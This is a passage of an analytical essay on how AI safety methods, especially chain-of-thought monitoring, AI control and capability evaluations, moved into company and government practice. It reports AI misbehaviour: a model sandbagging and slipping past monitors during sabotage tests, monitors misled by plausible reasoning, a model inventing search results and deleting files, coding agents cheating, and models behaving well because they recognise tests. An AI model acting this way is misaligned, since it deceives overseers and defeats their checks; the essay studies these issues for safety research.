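The company also can't count the violations that nobody flags. In this example, the first monitor misses ten. If the company checks a random 5% of the transcripts that the monitor passed, it has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95^10), and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Companies therefore need tests with planted violations to estimate how much their monitors miss, and the planted violations have to resemble real misbehaviour.

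Some dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in the monitored tasks. If a failure happens once in a million tasks on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't occur in the next million. Google DeepMind's prototype could therefore have reviewed every task perfectly and still found no such failure. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledged in December that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to observe.

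### The reasoning becomes harder to use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about one of the main things its monitors depend on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. The controllability scores rose very quickly:

| Model | CoT controllability |
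|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In March, OpenAI said it was good that models struggled to control their reasoning. If the tests are comparable, Astra can now control its reasoning about as well as the models tested in March could control their final answers.

OpenAI's most worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, so they don't prove that the model hides anything in normal use. In those tests, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded messages in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

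Lower monitorability makes some of the good news harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better, but it could also mean that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved in 200 tasks, and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 45% of Astra's, it would flag 180 tasks for Sol and 90 for Astra. OpenAI's other tests make this extreme case less likely, but the number of flags alone can't rule it out.

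In a later simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, read records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions but, surprisingly, 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give the number of records or explain the decline. The monitor may have accepted a plausible excuse in the model's reasoning. METR found a similar pattern in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Diario TI reports that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they involve models from different companies.

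Whether reading the chain of thought helps a monitor depends on what the model writes there. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, which seem to contradict these results, a monitor that read the reasoning caught far more cheating, but the model had often written openly that it planned to cheat. A good excuse may instead mislead the monitor. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, then investigate if either raises an alarm. That would catch more violations but also produce more false alarms, and reviewing those is already most of the work.

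The British institute also worried that models from the same family might share blind spots. It couldn't easily test this, because OpenAI had asked it to temporarily use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare with others.

### Recurrent depth or general capability?

Researchers disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor. One explanation is a change in the model's design. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think longer before writing each piece of their reasoning. Webtekno, a Turkish technology site, identifies the technique under debate as recurrent depth, in which a model processes a query several times without writing down every step.

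Researchers expect dangerous plans to appear in the chain of thought mainly because a model needs the text as working memory for long reasoning. This reason would weaken if a model could go through its layers several times before writing. As a simplified example, suppose a problem takes 600 sequential steps and one pass through the layers can perform 60. The model needs ten passes and has to write something after each. If it can make five passes before writing, it needs to write only twice, so a monitor would have much less to read for the same amount of reasoning.

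The other explanation is that reasoning becomes harder to monitor as models become more capable. OpenAI found in 2025 that larger models were usually harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. A stronger model may also be better at following any instruction, including one about how to write its reasoning. If the new design arrived only with Astra, it can't have caused the rise in controllability from 1.7% to 16.1% between the two earlier models. It could still have caused much of the later rise to 60.9%, so both explanations may be partly right.

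Training mistakes are another possible cause. During some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the AI graders could see the chain of thought, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI's analysis found no evidence that this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, so this explanation looks less likely. The review adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models.

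The best test would be to train two otherwise similar models, one with recurrent depth and one without, and compare how well they can be monitored at equal ability. Outsiders can't do this for Astra because its design is secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called a news report about the new technique "confused", but also worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

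OpenAI says it is still investigating the decline and that preserving CoT monitorability is a core goal of its research. It also concludes that developers need ways to check a model's aims that don't depend on reading its reasoning. One attempt is activation probes, which examine the model's internal activity directly, but OpenAI is still testing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

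### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

The disagreement over model design became public in October, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the July 2025 paper on CoT monitorability before they joined the company, and Wang had co-authored it. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by *Hindustan Times*, gives both sides' accounts.

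Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason more but write down fewer of their steps. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was also in contact with Greenblatt, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR.

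On 1 September, the news site The Information published its report on Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

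OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. It also says, in the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It hasn't said what that was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

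The researchers believe OpenAI fired them because of their safety work. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni thinks the researchers put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

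Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was her access to an executive's email. The company had granted that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked OpenAI to revoke it nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the *Journal* that the access itself wasn't the problem.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI hasn't released the findings that would support its decision, and a company that had punished its critics would have a strong reason to deny it. But all three researchers had openly criticised the pace or safety of AI development before they were fired. Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so. This is some evidence that the company tolerated criticism,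 at least for a while.

The dismissals could weaken outside review even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Reviewers need employees to explain how the systems work, and Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to them. He wants companies to set clear rules for such contact. OpenAI says it is committed to embedding outside assessors. In October it disclosed a pilot with METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share.

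Anthropic went further that month by giving METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Employees may share most information with METR, but not model architectures, which Anthropic considers too likely to leak. METR would need that information to investigate whether a new design was making Anthropic's models harder to monitor.

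## How fast the three moved compared with other safety research

Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs at OpenAI just over a year after leading the position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. By then, reading models' reasoning had gone from a recommendation to part of the company's daily work. The five adoption milestones show whether the other two subfields moved as quickly. The numbers in brackets are months since the first paper or test.

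| Milestone | Capability evaluations | AI control | CoT monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper or test | March 2023 | December 2023 | August 2022 |
| Teams and shared tools | By May 2024 (14) | October 2025 (22) | By November 2026 (51) |
| Company framework or system card | System card March 2023 (0); framework September 2023 (6) | February 2025 (14) | February 2025 (30) |
| Use by a government body | By May 2024 (14) | April 2025 (16) | By December 2026 (52) |
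| Legal duty | August 2025 (29) | Not reached | Not reached |

Several of these dates are judgment calls. The British institute's April 2025 paper on control was research, so a stricter count would start government use with its Control Red Team's later work with AI companies. For CoT monitoring, the last two dates are upper limits. OpenAI built its monitorability tests in December 2025, and the Beam team had reused them by November 2026, so the tools became available 40 to 51 months after the first proposal.

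Only capability evaluations have reached the legal milestone. The EU AI Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks. A company could use control or a CoT monitor to do so, but the Act mentions neither.

### Where the clock starts

Dangerous-capability evaluations took 6 months to enter a company framework, AI control took 14 and CoT monitoring took 30. "Two to three years" therefore fits CoT monitoring but is too long for the other two, though these intervals depend heavily on the starting date chosen.

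ARC's test of GPT-4 became public in March 2023, six months before Anthropic's first policy, but ARC could have begun the test at any time after the model finished training in August 2022. Counting from August makes the gap 13 months. Fairness researchers had proposed model cards by 2018, and counting from then makes it at least five years. Starting in 2022 or 2023 seems fairer, since the fairness researchers weren't looking for models that could copy themselves or help build weapons.

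The 14-month figure for control measures how long a new method took to get from an experiment to a company's policy. The worry behind the method is much older. Arb Research lists the escape of an AI kept in a "box" among the field's orthodox problems, and companies were guarding against untrusted insiders long before they had AI agents. Counting from Redwood Research's founding in June 2021 would make the interval 44 months.

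CoT monitoring looks slow partly because its 30-month interval is counted from a proposal, while the interval for control is counted from an experiment. Counting from July 2023, when Anthropic published its first tests of faithfulness, would shorten the interval to 19 months. Counting from OpenAI's large test of a monitor in March 2025 would make it negative, because Google DeepMind had put such a monitor in its policy a month earlier. Google DeepMind had committed to the method for future models before anyone had published good evidence that it worked on a frontier model.

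The measured time also depends on the finishing date, since a policy can describe a safeguard that is not yet in use. Anthropic's test results first led it to apply its stricter safeguards in May 2025, 26 months after the GPT-4 system card. OpenAI and Anthropic described working control systems in April 2026, 28 months after Redwood's paper. Dangerous-capability evaluations and AI control therefore each took two to three years to reach practical use. CoT monitoring took 44 months from the first proposal, or 13 months from OpenAI's experiment.

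### Papers and money in a growing field

All three subfields developed while safety research overall was growing very fast. Keyword searches of preprints, which researchers post online before formal publication, find 351 safety papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, nearly 11 times as many. The count rose by about a fifth in 2022, more than doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, and grew by 74% in 2025.

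These counts come from data one person collected on the field. The search counts each paper once but finds only papers that use certain phrases, so some of the increase may come from researchers who have started calling their work "AI safety" because the term has become popular.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* avoids that problem by having a language model read titles and abstracts. The model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It labeled 31 papers from 2021 and 744 from 2025 as safety research, a 24-fold increase. The total number of accepted papers grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so safety's share rose from 0.7% to 6.1%. The share reached 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

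Most of this growth came from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a safety organisation or funder that the project tracked. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers it could check were. The project uses a fixed list of organisations and estimates that it misses about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the change.

Other methods give very different totals. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built from citations. Its author started with about 350 known papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read those it confidently classified as safety research. The database contains close to 4,000 papers from more than five years, about as many as the keyword search finds for 2025 alone. The author suspects that most of them have little substance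 and were written mainly to advance academic careers, so more papers don't necessarily mean more progress.

Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by only around 20% a year. Its annual review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025, but Arb says this was partly because its team looked harder. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that safety makes up about 2% of all AI research, though safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall.

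The three fast-moving subfields account for little of this output:

| Research area | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Outputs listed by Arb Research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | About 200 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 10 |
| Capability evaluations | 55 | 56 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 17 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 10 |
| AI control | 9 | 22 |

The right-hand column combines several of Arb's lists for interpretability, scalable oversight and evaluations, so it may count some work twice. Its monitoring figure covers only CoT monitoring, while the conference figure may include other kinds.

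Evaluations, monitoring and control together make up about 5% of the safety papers at these conferences, compared with 28% for interpretability alone. Conference counts can miss a lot, because much of this work appears in preprints, reports and blog posts. Arb lists more than twice as many control outputs for one year as the conferences accepted in eight. But these subfields also had few people. Rough estimates for 2025 put 5 to 50 people on control full-time and 10 to 100 on CoT monitoring, compared with 100 to 200 on just one branch of interpretability.

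Control also entered company policy without a track record of published company research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine were about safety evaluations and none were about control. Google DeepMind added control measures to its safety framework only seven months after that period ended. The count leaves out unpublished work and assigns each paper to a single category, so some employees may already have been working on control. Delaney and colleagues didn't include control among the three areas they expected companies to keep neglecting.

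Grant records are a less reliable measure than paper counts. The collection that contains the keyword counts also lists about $96.7 million in grants for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, after Anthropic and OpenAI had written capability tests into their policies. Governments provided nearly four-fifths of the money, including $36.5 million for Canada's safety institute and $19.7 million for Australia's. Those two sums are announced budgets covering five and four years respectively, and much of that money was therefore still unspent in 2025.

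The list contains no grants for evaluations before 2024, although someone must have funded ARC's work on GPT-4. It also puts the British government's £100 million for its AI taskforce, the forerunner of its safety institute, under general support for the field. Both make evaluation funding look more sudden than it was.

Redwood received about $32 million in grants between 2021 and 2023, most of it before its first control paper, though the money wasn't necessarily for control. The list of grants has no separate entries for research on chain-of-thought faithfulness. AI companies did much of that research themselves, and their internal spending doesn't appear in grant records.

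### Interpretability: early papers, late use in releases

Interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations each moved more slowly than the three subfields or took a different path. But these comparison fields aren't a random sample of safety research, and other work also spread quickly, such as the classifiers Anthropic uses to block dangerous material. The comparison can show that some safety research moved much more slowly, but not how unusual the fast cases were.

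Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to identify which parts of a model carry out a particular computation, much as an engineer might work out a circuit diagram from a finished chip. Chris Olah and his colleagues published an influential series on mechanistic interpretability in March 2020, three years before the GPT-4 system card.

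A single unit inside a model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. If researchers found a feature for deception, a developer could watch for it even when the model's answers looked honest.

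Google DeepMind released a large open collection of sparse autoencoders in July 2024, which gave newcomers shared tools 52 months after Olah's series began. Interpretability took longer to reach release decisions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic translated some of the model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The release came 71 months after Olah's series began, which is an upper bound for this milestone because developers may have used interpretability in an earlier release audit.

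That is more than twice as long as CoT monitoring took to enter a company framework, but the length again depends on the starting date. Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a Claude model it offered to customers in May 2024, only 21 months before the audit of Opus 4.6. Interpretability researchers spent years on small models before they had tools for large ones, while ARC tested a frontier model in its first published evaluation.

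The delay had little to do with a lack of interest. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts, between March 2023 and February 2024, which research they thought would reduce the risk of catastrophe most. They were most enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, governance, and evaluations that examine a model's behaviour from outside. Anthropic added evaluations to its policy during the interviews, but the audit of Opus 4.6 came two years after they ended. The sample was small and partly depended on whom the interviewer could reach, but companies' papers show a similar interest. Of the 80 that Delaney and colleagues examined, 19 were about interpretability, more than twice as many as were about evaluations.

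Some researchers have since narrowed their goal. Arb Research describes "pragmatic interpretability" as using lightweight tools on specific safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. The activation probes in OpenAI's monitoring system fit this description.

### Scalable oversight: a team gained and lost

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they find hard to judge. It addresses a problem close to Wentworth's worry about slop.

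Delaney and colleagues describe several methods, including two proposed in 2018. In debate, two copies of an AI system argue and criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a person assisted by many copies of a trusted AI system. Developers train a new system to imitate this team, give people copies of the new system as assistants, and repeat the process.

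Researchers have also run experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, where they let a weak model supervise a much stronger one and measure how well the stronger one learns. This stands in for a future in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Scalable oversight got its most prominent team in July 2023, about five years after the debate proposal, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment group. OpenAI promised the group 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but dissolved it in May 2024 when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. In its review of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the group at OpenAI.

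Research continued elsewhere, and Arb lists six outputs on debate and four on weak-to-strong generalisation for 2025. But scalable oversight had lost much of its progress on the second milestone, and it has no clear date for reaching the third. None of the main company frameworks makes a model's release depend on the outcome of a debate, and Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate and iterated distillation were too early in development to help with deployed systems.

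Some closely related methods spread much further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed it as a safety technique and published an influential paper in 2017. Keyword searches find 25 papers on RLHF and similar methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Developers also began using AI systems instead of people for some of the feedback, which is a form of scalable oversight.

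RLHF took about five years to go from that paper to ChatGPT, longer than any of the three subfields took to enter a company framework. It has since become more widespread than any of them, but people rarely count it as safety research any more, because developers also use it to make models more helpful. Delaney and colleagues, however, include it with debate in a category for improving human feedback. That category made up 39% of company safety papers, so the share on the harder problem of oversight was smaller.

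### Agent foundations: no route into company policy

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents. Researchers ask, for example, how an agent should make decisions, what it means to pursue a goal, and whether an agent that rewrites itself would keep its original aims. According to Arb Research, they hope to discover what conditions an aligned system would have to meet, prove that some approaches can't work, and eventually design AI systems that remain safe as they improve themselves.

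The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned from public outreach to this kind of mathematics in 2013, so the subfield had a dedicated team almost from the start, ten years before the GPT-4 system card. In the 13 years since MIRI's shift, the research has had no clear route into a company framework, government testing or law, whereas capability evaluations passed all five milestones in 29 months.

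In 2024, MIRI shifted its focus from technical research to communications and policy. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which had hosted philosophical work on AI risk since 2005, closed in April of that year. Research on agent foundations continued without this support, and Arb Research lists ten outputs for 2025. The leading conferences also accepted three times as many papers on agent foundations as on control, so a shortage of papers can't explain why control entered company policy and agent foundations didn't. Keyword searches are especially unreliable for tracing the history of agent foundations because much of the research is older than the name.

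Opinion in the field had turned against relying heavily on theory. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts about the safety community's mistakes, and too much theoretical argument was one of the most common themes. Several also criticised MIRI, but nobody from the institute was available for an interview, so the findings contain little of its side.

The milestones also don't reflect how theory influenced other kinds of research. For example, ARC's test of GPT-4 drew on theorists' earlier arguments about why agents would seek resources.

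## Why these three moved fast: four explanations tested

Agent foundations had a dedicated institute and a ten-year head start on capability evaluations, so time and effort alone don't explain why companies adopted some kinds of safety research and not others. Four other explanations are plausible: researchers could test the methods on existing models, they had a clear account of the harm they wanted to prevent, AI companies wanted the methods, or governments wanted them.

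Comparing the three fast fields with the three slower ones gives a rough test of each explanation. If a slow field also had the supposed cause, that cause wasn't enough to make a field fast, and if a fast field lacked it, it wasn't necessary. Researchers' explanations of their own choices are also useful, especially if they gave them before anyone knew how the work would turn out.

### Tests on existing models

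If this explanation is right, a field should speed up once models are good enough to experiment on, and a field that has to wait for future systems should lag. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023), Beth Barnes, who founded the team that became METR, describes such a moment early in the history of evaluations. Her team told text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model released before GPT-4, to improve the program that let it run commands. One copy of the model sensibly asked another to search the code. The search found nothing, but the second copy invented matches and reported them to the first. In other attempts, the model deleted every file on its own server.

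Barnes said that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could copy itself. By 2023, models were still too weak to be dangerous, but their failures had become informative, because a tester could see that a model managed the first three steps and failed at the fourth.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, argued that theory had been the best option when researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and that the best work had since become empirical. His account fits the slow progress of agent foundations, which still offers little to test on a real model.

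AI control grew out of a question about existing methods. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra suggested spending the last 20 minutes on what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Greenblatt worked on the question for weeks, then months. Almost every promising method he could describe clearly was a way to stop a model from doing something or to catch it in the act.

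The two researchers liked control partly because they could test a safeguard, change it and test it again. They now think they "somewhat overrated" this advantage. UK AISI gives a similar reason for funding control research: the methods need no fundamental breakthroughs, and researchers can evaluate them on current models.

Control experiments aren't always quick, however. Redwood's first project took about four months, with two or three people working on it on average. The follow-up, in which a model could take many actions instead of submitting one piece of code, took 16 or 17 months. Shlegeris blames the longer time on divided attention and inexperienced staff, but also says the first project was lucky because it could use an existing collection of programming problems and a simple definition of disaster, whereas realistic settings for agents were painful to build.

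In 2023, at almost the same time as its work on control, Redwood had a project on detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates the readings people use to check its work. The project attracted much less attention than control. Greenblatt, who worked on it, still considers the idea reasonable, but the team took a long time to find a suitable setting, and the available models were too weak. He also blames his own execution, so the setting wasn't the only difference.

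### Why access to models wasn't enough for interpretability

Interpretability researchers also had company support and could experiment on existing models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Yet Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, told him that the field's most ambitious aim was probably dead.

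*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that interpretability lacked a good measure of progress. In the first half of 2024, Nanda's team measured how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct a model's internal activity in an understandable form, but improving this score didn't show whether the technique was useful. Nanda doesn't think he learned much in those months. When the team tried practical tasks instead, it found that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

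Redwood had developed similar doubts in December 2022, while running a training course in interpretability. For most problems they considered, Shlegeris and Greenblatt could think of an easier approach that didn't require explaining the model's workings in terms a human could understand.

The three fast fields had quicker and more meaningful feedback. An agent finishes a task or fails, an attack gets past the safeguards or doesn't, and a monitor catches the cheating or misses it. These results can mislead, but researchers can use them to decide what to try next. A researcher who explains part of a neural network may have no comparable way to find out whether the explanation is correct, let alone useful.

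This version of the explanation could be circular, because it's easy to call a field tractable after it has succeeded. Cotra's view is valuable because she gave it earlier, in interviews that ended in February 2024, before any company had put control into its policy. She said that researchers had "a lot of traction" on evaluations, which might provide up to 85% of what was needed. She saw no traction on mechanistic interpretability, though people hoped it could provide 100%.

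Nanda's team now picks problems it can study on current models and looks for an objective test after about two weeks of open-ended work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of the change, recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought. Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed perfectly well behaved because it recognised the tests. The researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. The model apparently stopped treating the situation as a test, and the researchers could continue the evaluation.

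Simple, testable interpretability therefore became useful sooner than attempts at full understanding. But Nanda adds that this work was possible only because models had become much more capable, so the change of method doesn't fully explain the progress.

### A clear danger that people still disputed

A clear threat model should help a field because researchers then know what to test and companies know what to prevent. Evaluations fit this explanation well, since each test starts from a threat model. Barnes's team chose self-replication because it appeared in many threat models and would probably come before some of the other threats. A model that breaks its own software while adding a small feature is unlikely to redesign itself into a superintelligence.

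Many people doubted the control researchers' threat model. In the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, seven of the 17 experts accepted, to some degree, the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner, whose 2021 paper had asked whether agents tend to seek power, also doubted the threat model. He said that language models, unlike the literal-minded genies of older arguments, usually understood a request from a few words, and he expected an AI takeover only if a person asked for one.

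Google DeepMind adopted control measures without taking a position on how likely deceptive alignment was. It could do this because control researchers had stated their assumption precisely, even though they hadn't shown it was probable, just as a bank can hire someone to test its security without suspecting its own staff. Greenblatt recalls that writing down the assumptions made the possible safeguards much clearer. According to Shlegeris, many earlier researchers hadn't decided whether their techniques were meant to prevent misalignment or to work despite it.

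People could also support monitoring for opposite reasons. Redwood wanted it because a model might be scheming. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) supports it because models had shown no very significant scheming or collusion, which meant developers could trust some models to monitor others. Both views justify building the same monitor, so companies didn't have to decide between them before building it.

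CoT monitoring needed even less agreement because it covers several kinds of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak) lists cheating on tasks, sabotage, obeying malicious instructions hidden in data, and deliberate underperformance. Cheating was already an everyday problem for people who built coding agents, so a monitor that catches it is useful even to engineers who have never worried about an AI takeover. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) reports that engineering teams still encountered cheating frequently despite significant efforts to eliminate it.

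A clear purpose wasn't enough to make the slower fields mature quickly, though. Hubinger wanted interpretability to detect deception, which he thought no other method could reliably rule out. Agent foundations researchers had long studied why an AI system might seek resources, but evaluators turned that concern into a test.

### What companies were willing to use

If self-interest explains companies' support for these fields, they should prefer methods that are cheap, solve a problem they already have, and don't delay a product. They should also lose interest when the methods become more expensive. In 2023, Barnes tried to explain why AI companies would agree to let test results constrain them. She thought any reasonable developer would promise not to build something that would kill everyone, provided it trusted the measurements and the auditors.

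She also expected conditional promises to be easier to obtain, because a company that thought danger was far away might agree to act if a test found it. METR then helped turn this idea into policy. Painter's *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes METR's work on both dangerous-capability tests and the company policies that specify when to strengthen security, so the evaluators were helping to create demand for their own tests.

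A promise to pause if a test requires it becomes more expensive as models improve. Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion. If the company sees a 5% chance that a test will require one, the expected cost is $50 million. If stronger models raise that chance to 50%, the expected cost rises to $500 million. Anthropic kept its commitment to pause while its models were clearly below the highest thresholds, and dropped it in 2026, when its tests had become much less able to rule out danger. Anthropic gave other reasons too, but the timing fits this explanation.

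The tests were never cheap. Barnes admitted that they required a lot of human work and judgement, but thought a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could spend a few per cent of that on checking it. Acting on a bad result can cost the company far more than running the test.

Redwood didn't find companies already asking for AI control. After its first paper, Shlegeris and Greenblatt planned to close the organisation and join AI companies, because they thought they would have to implement control from the inside. They later abandoned the plan. Shlegeris told Wiblin that people knew of perhaps 40 measures that together would probably remove much of the problem, and that none of them seemed very hard. But he had become far less optimistic about how many of them companies had the time or appetite to use. *White-box Methods for AI Control* (Nanda and Clymer, 2025) also discusses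 the need to show practical benefits before people inside a company will support a control measure.

Coding agents provided those benefits. By December 2025, Gleave had seen entire teams using them, including staff with no technical background. A company whose agents can change its own systems has an immediate reason to find out when one deletes data or ignores a restriction. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had working control systems by April 2026. It explains Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy less well, because that policy came before much of this use and mostly concerned future models.

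The least burdensome safeguards also had an advantage. For example, the "auto mode" in Claude Code adds a check while saving users time, and a CoT monitor reads text that a reasoning model writes anyway. Having people investigate every alert is expensive, and holding back a finished model is even more expensive.

Company interest didn't guarantee that a method would be used in practice. Greenblatt says that people at Anthropic had historically talked as if interpretability were likely to solve all safety problems, with other methods as a backup. He criticizes that view from outside the company, and Shlegeris adds that some Anthropic staff share his and Greenblatt's frustration. Companies supported research on both interpretability and scalable oversight, but had no easy way to use the results in release decisions.

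Demand for a method can also fall even if the method is cheap to run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was less monitorable than its predecessor. If a company can keep its models' reasoning readable only by giving up a more capable model, relying on chain-of-thought monitoring means forgoing that product.

### Policy pull came mostly after the first adoption

Of the three subfields, evaluations had the strongest government support, but that support can't explain the first company framework. Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit and the launch of the British institute. The company may have been anticipating regulation, which it hoped to influence, but no safety institute was yet asking for the tests.

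Government demand, first at the Seoul summit and then in the EU AI Act, helps explain why evaluations later spread so widely. Without it, they might have stayed confined to a few companies that already cared about catastrophic risk.

Barnes had hoped for this sequence. She proposed writing good standards, persuading friendly companies to sign them, and then giving governments the finished standards to make compulsory. She thought officials would welcome work they didn't have to do themselves. Events followed her plan fairly closely, but governments were also reacting to the sudden progress of models such as GPT-4, so her plan may be only part of the explanation.

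Control and CoT monitoring entered Google DeepMind's policy with much less government involvement. The UK AI Security Institute published its first listed control paper two months later, then work on model internals in July 2025 and on monitoring coding agents in December. Its staff must have started this work earlier, so they may have influenced companies informally. But no law or international agreement at the time called for either method by name.

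The institute has since given control practical support. It says it conducts and funds technical research as well as assessing risk, and it claims in an advertisement for a *Sub Team Lead* that partnerships with companies let it directly influence their control measures. Such support makes a method easier to adopt but does not force anyone to adopt it.

None of the slower fields had strong policy pull, so the comparison can't show whether a legal requirement would have brought interpretability or scalable oversight into use sooner, or only produced paperwork about methods that weren't ready.

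### Readable reasoning as a lucky by-product

For CoT monitoring, a change in commercial models explains the timing better than any one of the four explanations. Korbak recalls that ten years earlier, researchers expected agents to be black boxes that reasoned entirely in numbers. "But we were lucky," he says, because companies ended up with models that reason in ordinary language before they act.

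OpenAI's o1 arrived 25 months after Lanham's proposal, and Google DeepMind added a chain-of-thought monitor to its safety policy within another five months. Most of the 30 months between the proposal and the policy therefore passed before reasoning models existed. Companies built those models because written reasoning improved their results, and safety researchers could also make use of that reasoning by reading it.

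This also explains why the opportunity might disappear. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes warns that people had started to assume that models reason well only "out loud in English". A company that finds a better way for models to reason has a commercial reason to use it, even if people can't read the reasoning.

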